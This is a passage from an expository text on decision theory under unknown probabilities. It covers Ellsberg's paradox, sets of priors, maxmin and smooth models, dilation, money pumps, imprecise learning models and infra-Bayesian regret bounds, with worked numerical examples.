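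Suppose such a person has a single prior, which gives black probability b. Since there are only two prizes, an expected-utility maximiser wants the higher chance of $100. Preferring Red to Black then means ⅓ > b. Red-or-yellow wins with probability 1 − b, so preferring Black-or-yellow means ⅔ > 1 − b, or b > ⅓. No value of b satisfies both conditions. Buchak's risk-weighted rule doesn't allow both preferences either, because an agent that follows it also wants the higher chance of winning when there are only two prizes.

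The choices violate the sure-thing principle. Red and Black both pay $0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both bets turns them into Red-or-yellow and Black-or-yellow, and the preference reverses.

Experimenters have found this *ambiguity aversion* in students, managers, actuaries and trade union leaders. But Machina and Siniscalchi report that people often prefer an unknown chance when the known chance of winning is small, perhaps because they hope the unknown one is larger. Ambiguity aversion also shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets.

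The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was himself tempted by Ellsberg's choices, but he argued against them in 1961. Someone who makes these choices prefers Red to Black and Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow, so they should prefer a coin toss between Red and Black-or-yellow to a coin toss between Black and Red-or-yellow. But whichever ball is drawn, exactly one bet in each pair wins. Both tosses therefore give an even chance of $100, so there is no reason to prefer either.

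The argument relies on independence, the assumption that a preference between bets survives mixing. A defender of Ellsberg's choices can reply that mixing removes what was wrong with the bets. Black does badly if there are few black balls and Red-or-yellow does badly if there are many, so if a fair coin decides between them, the overall chance of winning doesn't depend on the unknown proportion.

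Expected utility theory can accommodate Ellsberg's choices, as it can Allais's, if we redescribe the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people may value winning at known odds more than at unknown odds, perhaps because known odds save them the work of estimating a probability.

### Maxmin expected utility

A set of priors represents an agent's beliefs by several probability functions, each of which obeys the usual laws of probability. The agent has a definite probability for an event if the functions agree on it, and a range if they do not. In Ellsberg's urn, the widest set that fits the evidence contains every prior that gives red a probability of ⅓ and black a probability between 0 and ⅔. The set does not indicate that some of these priors are more likely to be correct than others.

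Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that the agent should value an act by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors, C:

V(A) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(A(s)).

The agent then chooses the act with the highest value, so economists call the rule *maxmin expected utility*. Unlike the maximin rule for lotteries, which uses the worst outcome, it uses the expected utility under the worst probability function.

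If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, Red is worth ⅓, Black 0, Red-or-yellow ⅓ and Black-or-yellow ⅔, so the agent makes Ellsberg's choices. It values Black as if all 60 unknown balls were yellow and Red-or-yellow as if they were all black, so no single prior gives both values.

Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness and transitivity but weakened independence. In their theory, mixing two acts with the same constant act, whose outcome does not depend on the state, preserves their ranking, but mixing them with other acts may change it. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two acts finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but a fair coin toss between them is worth ⅓, because it gives half the chance of drawing one of the 60 black or yellow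 balls, however many of them are black.

The rule has some unwelcome results on this urn. An agent who follows it values Red-or-yellow no more than Red, although it wins whenever Red does and also on yellow. The agent also prefers a cent for certain to a free ticket on black.

A narrower set of priors avoids these results. If black's probability ranges from 2/9 to 4/9, Black is worth 2/9 and Red-or-yellow is worth 5/9. The agent still makes Ellsberg's choices, as it does whenever the range includes probabilities both below and above 1/3.

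Ellsberg suggested a way to narrow the set. The agent forms a best estimate, gives it some weight, and gives the rest to the worst of the other priors it finds reasonable. Suppose it gives half the weight to a best estimate that black and yellow are equally likely. A bet on black is then worth ½ · ⅓ + ½ · 0 = 1/6. But the agent now has to decide how much to trust its estimate, and its information about the urn doesn't settle that any more than it settles the number of black balls.

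### Giving weight to the best case

The *α-maxmin* rule makes the agent less pessimistic by averaging the lowest and highest expected utilities:

V(A) = α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility).

With α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility, and with α = 0 the agent considers only the most favourable prior. For the widest set of priors on Ellsberg's urn, Black is worth ⅔ · (1 − α) and Red-or-yellow is worth 1 − ⅔ · α. The agent makes Ellsberg's choices if α is above ½. With α = ¾, for example, Black is worth 1/6 and Red-or-yellow ½.

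This rule also violates full independence. Unlike maxmin, it doesn't require uncertainty aversion, so an agent with a low α can prefer unknown chances to known ones. Machina and Siniscalchi note that economists have no general set of axioms that characterises the rule.

We can't always separate an agent's pessimism, as measured by α, from its ignorance, as measured by the set of priors. On this urn, an agent with α = ¾ and the widest set of priors assigns every bet the same value as a maxmin agent whose probabilities for black run from 1/6 to ½.

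The rule can also fail to favour a clearly better bet, because it uses only the lowest and highest expected utilities. Suppose some of the 60 unknown balls may be green. A bet on black and a bet on black or yellow then both have an expected utility between 0 and ⅔. The agent is therefore indifferent between them whatever α is, although the second bet also wins if the ball is yellow.

### Unanimity and the status quo

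The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that keeps independence and drops completeness. The agent finds one act at least as good as another if and only if the first has at least as much expected utility under *every* prior in the set. This is the multi-utility representation with several probability functions in place of several utility functions.

On Ellsberg's urn, the agent prefers Red-or-yellow to Red, since it is no worse on any prior and better on most. But the agent has a preference gap between Red and Black, because Red is better if there are fewer than 30 black balls and Black is better if there are more. It also has a gap between Red-or-yellow and Black-or-yellow. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either bet in each of these two pairs, so they allow the usual choices but don't explain why people make them.

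Bewley added an assumption of inertia, which says that the agent keeps what it already has unless an alternative is better by the unanimity rule. This settles many choices, but makes them depend heavily on where the agent starts. For example, two agents who value money linearly and have the same set of priors may choose differently between a ticket for Red and a ticket for Black because each already holds a different one.

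- The first could swap Red for Black plus $30. If there are no black balls, that is worth only $30, while Red is worth $33.33. So it refuses.
- The second could swap Black for Red plus $30, which is worth $63.33 on every prior. If all 60 unknown balls are black, Black is worth $66.67. So it refuses too.

Each agent turns down the other's ticket even with $30 added. They have the same beliefs and values, so only the ticket each started with can explain why they choose differently. Keeping what one has may make sense when switching is costly, but swapping these tickets costs nothing.

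### The smooth model

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model that takes every prior in the set into account. The agent assigns a probability M(P) to each prior P, and values an act by

V(A) = Σ_P M(P) · φ(EU_P(A)),

where EU_P(A) is the act's expected utility on P, and φ is a function that rises with expected utility. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves as if it had a single prior, the average of all the priors weighted by M. If φ flattens out as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one prior to another, much as someone with square-root utility dislikes variation in money.

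Suppose the agent thinks that the unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and that φ(x) = √x.

- Red: √(1/3) = 0.577.
- Black: ½ · √(2/3) + ½ · √0 = 0.408.
- Red-or-yellow: ½ · √(1/3) + ½ · √1 = 0.789.
- Black-or-yellow: √(2/3) = 0.816.

The agent makes Ellsberg's choices. Squaring its value for a bet gives the known chance of $100 that the agent would find exactly as good as that bet, and we can compare this chance with the other rules' values.

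| Bet | Maxmin | α-maxmin, α = ¾ | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Black | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Red-or-yellow | 33.3% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Black-or-yellow | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The smooth model gives up the sure-thing principle for bets on the urn and, in effect, the assumption that a two-stage lottery is as good as the simple lottery with the same overall chances. The agent's overall probability of winning is ⅓ whether it bets on Red or Black, but the agent treats uncertainty about the contents of the urn differently from uncertainty about the draw. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, people who treated two-stage lotteries as equivalent to simple ones were typically not ambiguity averse. This supports the model as a description of how people choose, but it also suggests that ambiguity aversion may be partly a failure to combine probabilities.

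The agent's choices now depend on the probabilities it assigns to the priors, and it may have no better grounds for those than for a single prior. Keynes asked whether someone who knows nothing about an urn should treat every proportion as equally likely, or each ball as equally likely to be either colour. In the smooth model, the answer affects even a bet on a single draw. If the agent thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, a bet on Black is as good as a 29.3% chance of $100. If it treats each unknown ball as an independent coin toss, the bet is as good as a 33.2% chance, and the preference for Red almost disappears.

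These probabilities can also be hard to discover. An experimenter can settle bets on the contents of an urn by opening it, but nothing comparable would settle a bet on which prior about nuclear war is the right one. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji acknowledge that their model may need evidence beyond the agent's observable choices.

### Agents with several sets of priors

Bewley's rule gives up completeness but not transitivity. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a wider class of preferences that can violate both. They ask us to imagine an agent with several "selves", each with its own set of priors. A self finds act A at least as good as act B if A does at least as well on all its priors. The agent finds A at least as good as B if at least one self does. In symbols, A ≽ B if and only if

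max over selves of (min over that self's priors of [EU_P(A) − EU_P(B)]) ≥ 0.

These are *generalised Bewley preferences*. If there is only one self, they reduce to Bewley's rule. If each self has a single prior, the agent finds A at least as good as B whenever some prior supports that ranking. In that case the preferences are complete, because any prior supports one ranking or the other, but they need not be transitive.

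Suppose an agent that values money linearly can bet $100 on rain tomorrow or on a candidate winning an election. The agent has two selves. Both give rain a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but one gives the candidate a 0.3 probability of winning and the other gives her 0.7.

Completeness fails when the agent compares the bet on rain with $50 for sure. Each self has some priors that favour the bet and some that favour the money, so neither self can rank the two options, and the agent cannot either.

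In the election example, the agent's preferences aren't transitive. It finds $60 at least as good as the bet on the candidate, because the first self values the bet at $30. It also finds the bet at least as good as $65, because the second self values the bet at $70. But it doesn't find $60 at least as good as $65, because both selves prefer more money.

Nakamura and Yanagita show how to repair each failure by adding a second test, in which *every* self must have *some* prior that supports the ranking. If a ranking needs to pass only one of the tests, preferences are complete. In the example, both selves have some priors that favour the bet on rain and others that favour $50, so the agent becomes indifferent between them. If a ranking must pass both tests, the agent can no longer rank a worse sure prize above an uncertain act and that act above a better sure prize. The first self has no prior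 that supports ranking the election bet above $65, and the second has none that supports ranking $60 above the bet, so the agent accepts neither ranking.

One of the two repairs makes it easier to reach a ranking, while the other makes it harder. An agent can satisfy both conditions by averaging the results of the two tests. The same methods could help a group decide when it consults several experts who each have a range of probabilities, although the theorems do not determine how much the group should value being decisive.

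### How people choose when chances are unknown

Ellsberg's bets give each person only a few choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* uses a richer experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, with three possible states. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of ⅓, but knew only that the other two had a combined probability of ⅔, as with the colours in Ellsberg's urn.

In each of 50 rounds, subjects divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid one token if its state occurred, and prices varied between rounds. Subjects could avoid the unknown chances by buying equal amounts of the first and third securities. Some did so almost every time, even when one was much cheaper than the other.

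Dembo, Kariv, Polisson and Quah tested how closely each subject's choices fitted various models, without assuming a particular utility function for money. Their score measures how far they would have to shrink the budgets to remove every conflict with a model. A score of 1 means the choices fit perfectly. At a score of 0.9, each choice must be at least as good, under the model, as every portfolio that cost up to 90% of the budget, but it can be worse than some of the more expensive ones. We can think of the subject as wasting up to 10% of the budget through inconsistent choices.

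None of the 154 subjects fitted expected utility perfectly. The shares with scores above 0.9 were:

| Model | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| α-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any model in the multiple-prior class | 68.2% |

The multiple-prior class includes the maxmin, α-maxmin and smooth models, and is broader than all of them because it requires only that a subject's preferences treat the two uncertain states alike and respect the known probabilities. The 68.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of subjects that any of these models could fit at that level. A broader class also fits more choices simply because it rules out fewer. To check whether this explained the better fit, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose partly at random. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones with similar single-prior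 scores, which suggests that the real subjects' departures were partly systematic.

The comparison with expected utility used equal probabilities for all three states, but other single priors did no better on average. The best-fitting value of α was usually only slightly above ½, so most subjects were at most mildly ambiguity averse. Expected utility fitted about as well here as in a similar experiment where subjects knew all three probabilities. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to have little to do with unknown probabilities.

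These results describe how people choose, and a model can fit those choices because it captures people's mistakes. Only one subject's choices perfectly fitted even the multiple-prior class, so nearly everyone violated its minimal requirements. Few would conclude from this that a rational agent may ignore known probabilities. Whether a rational agent may avoid unknown probabilities depends on arguments such as Raiffa's, and on whether an agent with a set of priors can learn from evidence and carry out its plans.

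## Learning and planning with a set of priors

An agent with a set of priors can use rules such as maxmin and E-admissibility to evaluate one bet. These rules can give odd results when the agent faces several bets in a row or receives evidence before choosing.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagined an agent that cares only about money, values it linearly, and can take either, both or neither of two bets on a proposition H.

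| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent must decide on A before B. It knows that both offers are coming, and it learns nothing about H between them. If it gives H a single probability p, A is worth 15 − 25p and B is worth 25p − 10. A is favourable if p is below 0.6 and B is favourable if p is above 0.4, so at least one of the bets is favourable whatever the value of p.

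Now suppose the agent's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing A is best under some priors and refusing B is best under others, so E-admissibility permits each refusal if the agent considers the bets one at a time. The agent may therefore refuse both and get nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed it $5.

Elga found no acceptable rule that avoids this result, so he concluded that a perfectly rational agent has a single prior. The agent could bet as if its probability were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. But it would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and evidence too weak to determine a probability should not determine an exact price. The agent could instead discard the priors that disagree with its choices, so after refusing A it would keep only probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. But then someone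 who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, even though the choice of coat is not evidence about the weather.

A third possibility is to refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga objects that once the agent has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same monetary consequences as it would if A had never been on offer. An agent that cares only about money therefore has no reason to treat the two situations differently. Gustafsson uses the same premise to object to the lawyer who refuses A⁻ because of an earlier choice.

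Foresight rescues the maxmin agent. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works out the lowest expected winnings from each combination of choices:

| | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will accept B if and only if it accepts A. Its first choice is therefore between a guaranteed $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended maxmin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

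Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maxmin agent never refuses both bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H, provided it is certain that it will choose rationally and keep the same beliefs about H. The proof does not extend to E-admissibility or maximality. These rules may permit either choice at the second bet, so the agent cannot work out what it will do there. Mahtani also doubts the maxmin reply, arguing that imprecise beliefs make an agent's betting unstable and therefore hard for the agent itself to predict.

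Other philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both bets. Sarah Moss suggests that the agent "identifies with" one prior in its set and rarely switches to another. Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud assess sequences of choices, and reject any sequence that no prior in the set recommends. Seamus Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) tests these proposals on Ellsberg's urn. The agent chooses between Red and Black on one draw and then, before seeing the result, between Red-or-yellow and Black-or-yellow on another. No single prior recommends both of the usual choices, so all three proposals rule out that combination. The requirement that makes the agent take one of Elga's bets therefore also prevents it from showing ambiguity aversion, and allowing for ambiguity aversion was one of the reasons for using a set of priors.

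### Free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by receiving free evidence, since evidence can improve a decision and the agent can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. The proof assumes that the agent updates by conditionalisation, meaning that its new probability for a proposition is its old probability for that proposition given the evidence. It also assumes that receiving the evidence doesn't change the value of the outcomes. Learning the end of a novel can violate this assumption, because it can make the novel less enjoyable to read.

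*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X contains eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y contains two black and eight white. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and the agent can take a bet that wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white.

- Without knowing the urn, the agent gives black a probability of ½. The bet is worth ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = $1, so the agent takes it.
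- If the agent learns that the urn is X, the bet is worth 0.8 · 3 − 0.2 · 1 = $2.20. If the urn is Y, the bet is worth −$0.20 and the agent refuses it. Learning the urn before choosing is therefore worth ½ · 2.20 + ½ · 0 = $1.10.

In general, if e ranges over the possible pieces of evidence and a over the available acts,

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e).

The average of the maximums, on the left, is never less than the maximum of the averages, on the right, because an agent that can choose the best act for each piece of evidence does at least as well on average as one that must choose a single act for all of them.

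### Dilation

With a set of priors, evidence can make an agent's beliefs less definite. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair, so every prior gives heads (H) a probability of ½. Let U be an unrelated proposition, such as that there is life on a distant planet. The probability of U, u, ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the priors. If the agent then learns that H and U have the same truth value, each prior's probability for H changes from ½ to u, so the probability of H now also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

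On each prior, H and U are both true with probability ½ · u, and both false with probability ½ · (1 − u). The chance that they match is therefore ½ whatever u is. Given that they match, the probability of heads is

(½ · u) / ½ = u.

The agent's probability for heads has spread from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent had learned that H and U differ, its probability for heads would be 1 − u, which covers the same range. Statisticians call this spreading *dilation*.

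Dilation seems strange because the agent can foresee that, whatever it hears, it will lose a definite belief about a coin it knows to be fair. But the news is relevant to the coin because it links the coin to U, on which the priors disagree. Under a prior that gives U a probability of 0.9, a match is strong evidence for heads, while under one that gives U a probability of 0.1, it is strong evidence for tails.

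Suppose the agent can bet on the coin, winning $3 on heads and losing $1 on tails. Before the agent learns whether H and U match, the bet's expected value is $1 on every prior. Afterwards it is 4p − 1 dollars, where p is the updated probability of heads, so it ranges from −$0.60 to $2.60 across the priors. A maxmin agent would therefore take the bet before learning the answer but refuse it afterwards. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount below $1 to avoid learning the answer.

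Good's theorem still holds for each prior separately. For example, if u is 0.9, the best plan is to bet only if H and U match, which is worth ½ · 2.60 = $1.30. If u is 0.1, the best plan is to bet only if they differ. The evidence is useful on both priors, but the best way to use it depends on the prior. The agent could also plan to bet whatever the evidence, which is worth $1 on every prior, but it would prefer to abandon that plan after either piece of news.

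Bradley and Steele show that maximality may permit an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. They consider this a reason to prefer maximality to maxmin. However, the same permissiveness also allows an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets.

### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

The maxmin agent's payment to avoid the news is an instance of a more general problem. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argue that any agent with complete and transitive preferences is open to a money pump if it has both of the following preferences:

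- It prefers a bet on H to a bet on U.
- It prefers a bet *against* H to a bet *against* U.

An agent fits this description if it prefers betting on either side of a fair coin to betting either for or against the existence of extraterrestrial life, when all four bets have the same prize. The argument does not require the agent to use maxmin or to have a set of priors.

Its main premise, *Learning Elimination*, is that once an agent has learned E, its preference between two acts depends only on what the acts yield in states compatible with E. If someone holding lottery tickets learns that the winning number is 5 or 18, their payoffs on 7 no longer matter. The sure-thing principle concerns preferences the agent has *before* it learns anything. An agent can make Ellsberg's choices, and so violate the sure-thing principle, while accepting Learning Elimination.

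The first part of the argument shows that news about whether H and U match must upset one of the two preferences:

1. Suppose the agent learns that they match. A bet on H now pays exactly when a bet on U does, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the bets against H and U.
2. Suppose instead it learns that they differ. A bet on U now pays exactly when a bet against H does, and a bet against U pays exactly when a bet on H does.
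3. By completeness, the agent must then find betting against H at least as good as betting on H, or the reverse.
4. If it finds betting against H at least as good, it also finds betting on U at least as good as betting on H. Its first preference has gone whichever news it receives.
5. If it finds betting on H at least as good, it also finds betting against U at least as good as betting against H. Its second preference has gone whichever news it receives.

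In either case, the agent now prefers some bet X to another bet Y, but knows that it will find Y at least as good once it hears the news. The second part of the argument uses this reversal to build a money pump. Suppose a maxmin agent has the coin and the range for U described above, and each bet is a ticket that pays $100 if it wins. The agent holds a ticket on heads and owes a $1 fee on it.

1. It can pay another dollar to keep the ticket and end the matter, or wait for the news.
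2. If it waits, it can then keep the ticket and pay only the original fee, or swap it for a ticket on U with no fee.

After the news, the agent values the ticket on U at $10 and the ticket on heads at $10, or $9 after the fee, so it would decline the swap. Before the news, it values the ticket on U at $10 and the ticket on heads at $50, or $48 after both fees. It therefore pays the extra dollar, although it could have kept its ticket for free by waiting and then declining the swap. It would have paid up to $39 extra.

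Elga and Gustafsson also construct a pump for naive agents. Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion needed more assumptions, such as a modified version of Savage's axioms or a stronger form of backward induction. An opponent can still reject several premises. Bewley and Levi reject completeness, so their agent may have no preference between betting on H and betting against it, which stops the argument at step 3. But that agent faces the pumps for preference gaps.

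### Rectangular sets of priors

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published a remedy that keeps complete preferences and Learning Elimination but restricts which sets of priors an agent may have. They require the set to be *rectangular*, which means that if we take the probabilities of the possible pieces of evidence from one prior, and the probabilities conditional on each piece of evidence from any prior in the set, the combination is always in the set too. A maxmin agent with a rectangular set values a plan the same way whether it evaluates the whole plan at once or works backwards from the later choices.

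The set in the coin example is not rectangular. It contains a prior on which heads has probability 0.1 if H and U match, and another on which heads has probability 0.1 if they differ, but no prior on which both hold. A rectangular set has to include that combination, which gives heads an overall probability of ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.1. With such a set, the agent's initial probability for heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so it refuses the $3 bet from the start and has no reason to avoid the news.

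This removes the reversal by making the agent treat a coin it knows to be fair as if it could be heavily biased. The agent also values a ticket on heads and a ticket on U at $10 each, so it no longer has the preferences that Elga and Gustafsson's argument requires.

Ellsberg's urn gives a similar result. Suppose that the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before the bet pays out. In the original set of priors, the probability that the ball is not yellow ranges from ⅓ to 1, and so does the probability of red given that it is not yellow. If the set must include every combination of these two probabilities, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. A maxmin agent then values Black-or-yellow at 0 and Red-or-yellow at ⅓, which reverses one of Ellsberg's choices.

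Rectangularity also depends on which evidence the agent expects. A set that is rectangular for one question may not be for another, so an agent may need different priors about the same urn if it expects a different question. This is acceptable if the set describes how the agent will make a particular series of decisions, but harder to accept if the set is supposed to represent what the evidence supports.

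### Plans that shape what the agent learns

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the agent's original set of priors but change how the agent updates it. Their rules discard some priors after the news so that the initially best plan remains best. In the coin example, the plan was to bet on heads whatever the news. The bet is favourable only if the probability of heads is above 0.25, so the agent can discard every prior that now gives heads a lower probability. The bet's lowest expected value is then zero, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

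These rules need not violate Learning Elimination within a single decision problem. But they make the agent's preferences after learning depend on the problem it faces and the plan it made, whereas Elga and Gustafsson assume that the evidence alone determines them. The drawback is that the agent's beliefs also depend on its plan. Suppose a second agent has the same priors and hears the same news, but planned to take a similar bet on tails. It would discard the priors that give heads more than 0.75. The first agent's probability for heads would then range from 0.25 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.1 to 0.75, although they have the same evidence, so Elga's complaint about the raincoat applies here too.

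A resolute agent keeps all its priors and bets on heads because it planned to. It avoids paying to remain ignorant, but after the news the bet's lowest expected value is −$0.60, so taking the bet goes against the agent's own maxmin ranking. Like the resolute coffee drinker, the agent has to explain why an old plan should outweigh a present preference.

One can also reject Learning Elimination itself. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* gives a rule for ambiguity-averse agents that keeps track of earlier bets. Suppose black and yellow each have a probability between 2/9 and 4/9, and the two always add up to ⅔. The agent will get a $9 bet on black if a coin lands heads and a $9 bet on yellow if it lands tails. Before the toss, this arrangement is worth $3 on every prior. After heads, a maxmin agent that considered the bet on black in isolation would value it at $2. The proposed rule still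 values it at $3 because the agent, like the mother with one treat to give, takes into account what might have happened: it could have had the bet on yellow. The agent therefore has no reason to pay for another toss.

### Why an agent with every prior never learns

Including every possible prior prevents an agent from learning, although someone who knows nothing about a question might want to do so because it seems suitably modest.

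Suppose the agent wants to predict whether a drawing pin will land point up. Statisticians often represent a prior about such chances by two positive numbers, a and b, which work like imaginary observations of the pin landing point up and point down. After n real successes in N trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

(n + a) / (N + a + b).

Suppose the pin has landed point up in 90 of 100 trials. A prior with a = b = 1 gives 91/102, or about 0.89, as the probability that it lands point up next time. But a prior with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 gives about 0.0001, and reversing these numbers gives about 0.99999. If the agent has every prior of this kind, its probabilities for the next trial still include every value between 0 and 1. More trials don't narrow this range. Enough trials would bring the probability from any one prior close to the observed frequency, but after any number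 of trials, some priors have a or b so large that their probabilities have barely changed.

Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*, published in 1996, fixes this by limiting how stubborn the priors can be. It sets a + b equal to a constant s, and lets a take any value between 0 and s. After n successes in N trials, the probability of another success ranges from

n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s).

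The range has a width of s/(N + s), so it covers everything from 0 to 1 before the first trial and shrinks as evidence accumulates. With s = 2:

| Successes | Trials | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.882 | 0.902 |

The model also avoids a problem Keynes raised with treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Suppose someone draws 100 marbles from a bag, replacing each one, and 90 are red. If the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each category, its probability for red on the next draw is 91/102 (about 0.89) if it distinguishes only red from not red, but 91/110 (about 0.83) if it distinguishes ten colours. Walley's range for red is the same however the agent divides up the other colours.

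The agent still has to choose s, which determines how fast it learns. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2, but thin evidence about the marbles doesn't determine s any better than it determines a prior. The model also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter and that the agent observes each result correctly. In 2009 Alberto Piatti and colleagues showed that even a small chance of error can stop the agent from learning. The set includes priors on which red marbles are almost certainly extremely rare. An agent with one of these priors would have to revise it after seeing one red marble if every observation were reliable, but if any observation could be mistaken, it could attribute every apparent red marble to error.

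### Infra-Bayesian learning theory

The models so far assume that the truth is compatible with at least one of the agent's complete hypotheses. An agent learning about a world much larger than itself may have no such hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have been developing *infra-Bayesianism* since 2020 to obtain guarantees in this situation.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that a bus is always late on even-numbered days, with no restriction on what happens on odd-numbered days. It can be true even if no pattern the agent could represent fits the odd-numbered days. The agent gives each hypothesis h a weight w(h), and values a plan by

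V(plan) = Σₕ w(h) · min over P in h of EU_P(plan).

This combines an ordinary prior over hypotheses with maxmin within each one. The agent still has to weight the hypotheses, but no longer has to assign probabilities to everything they leave open.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the reversal in the coin example by rejecting Learning Elimination. After the news, for each prior, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if the news had been different. Suppose the agent planned to bet on heads in either case, and then learns that H and U match. Under a prior that gives U probability u, betting after a match contributes ½ · (4u − 1) to the plan's original expected value, and betting after a mismatch contributes ½ · (3 − 4u).

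- If the agent bets, the two contributions add up to $1 on every prior.
- If it refuses, only the second contribution remains. Its lowest value is −$0.30, when u is 0.9.

So the agent bets as planned, without discarding any priors or acting against its preferences. But those preferences now depend on what it would have won from a mismatch that it knows did not happen, and Gustafsson objects to this.

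The theory measures learning by *regret*, the difference between what the agent receives and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known which hypothesis was true. In a simple case, there are k hypotheses, one of which is true, and under each hypothesis a particular action always yields at least a certain payoff. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action with the highest guarantee among the remaining hypotheses, and discards a hypothesis when its action yields less than the guaranteed amount. The true hypothesis is never discarded, so the highest remaining guarantee is never below the true one. Any payoff below the true guarantee therefore eliminates a false hypothesis. This can happen at most k − 1 times, and each time adds at most 1 to the regret, so total regret is at most k − 1, however long the agent plays and whatever else happens in the world.

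Learning is slower when hypotheses guarantee only average payoffs, because a low payoff may then be bad luck. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices in which the agent sees only the outcome of the action it takes. Each action has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different one from the set every round. Kosoy proves that the expected regret of an algorithm called IUCB over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound assumes the true sets belong to a known class of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, and its size depends on the dimension and geometry of that class. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

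*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to problems in which actions also affect the agent's later situation. One type of hypothesis in the paper specifies one recommended action for each situation. It predicts only that, if the agent takes this action, the expected reward plus a value assigned to the next situation will be at least some constant. It makes no prediction about other actions.

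If the true hypothesis guarantees little reward, an agent can have low regret and still earn far less than it could have, because the parts of the world that the hypothesis doesn't describe may be much more favourable than the worst case. The regret bounds also cover only the rounds of experience needed, not the computation needed to choose an action in each round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies that computation.

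## When thinking takes time: deciding how long to deliberate

An agent can have complete preferences and a single prior and still be unable to find its best option in time. Chess is an example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Schwarz points out in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his book, that a game between two ideally rational players would therefore end in a resignation or an agreed draw before the first move. Real players know the rules and want to win, but they cannot do the calculation.

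### Why the best option can be out of reach

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions at each step. If it looks 20 steps ahead, it has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare. A computer checking a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years. There are even more plans if the agent's actions can depend on what it observes. With two possible actions and one yes-or-no observation at each step, there are 128 plans for three steps and over two billion for five.

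Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Fifty propositions can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, so an agent that stored a probability for each combination would need over a quadrillion numbers.

A problem with many possible solutions can still be easy to solve. A navigation app finds the shortest route across a city without checking every route, because it can discard many at once. But computer scientists have proved that no comparably fast method works in general for reasoning about probabilities or for planning, unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false.

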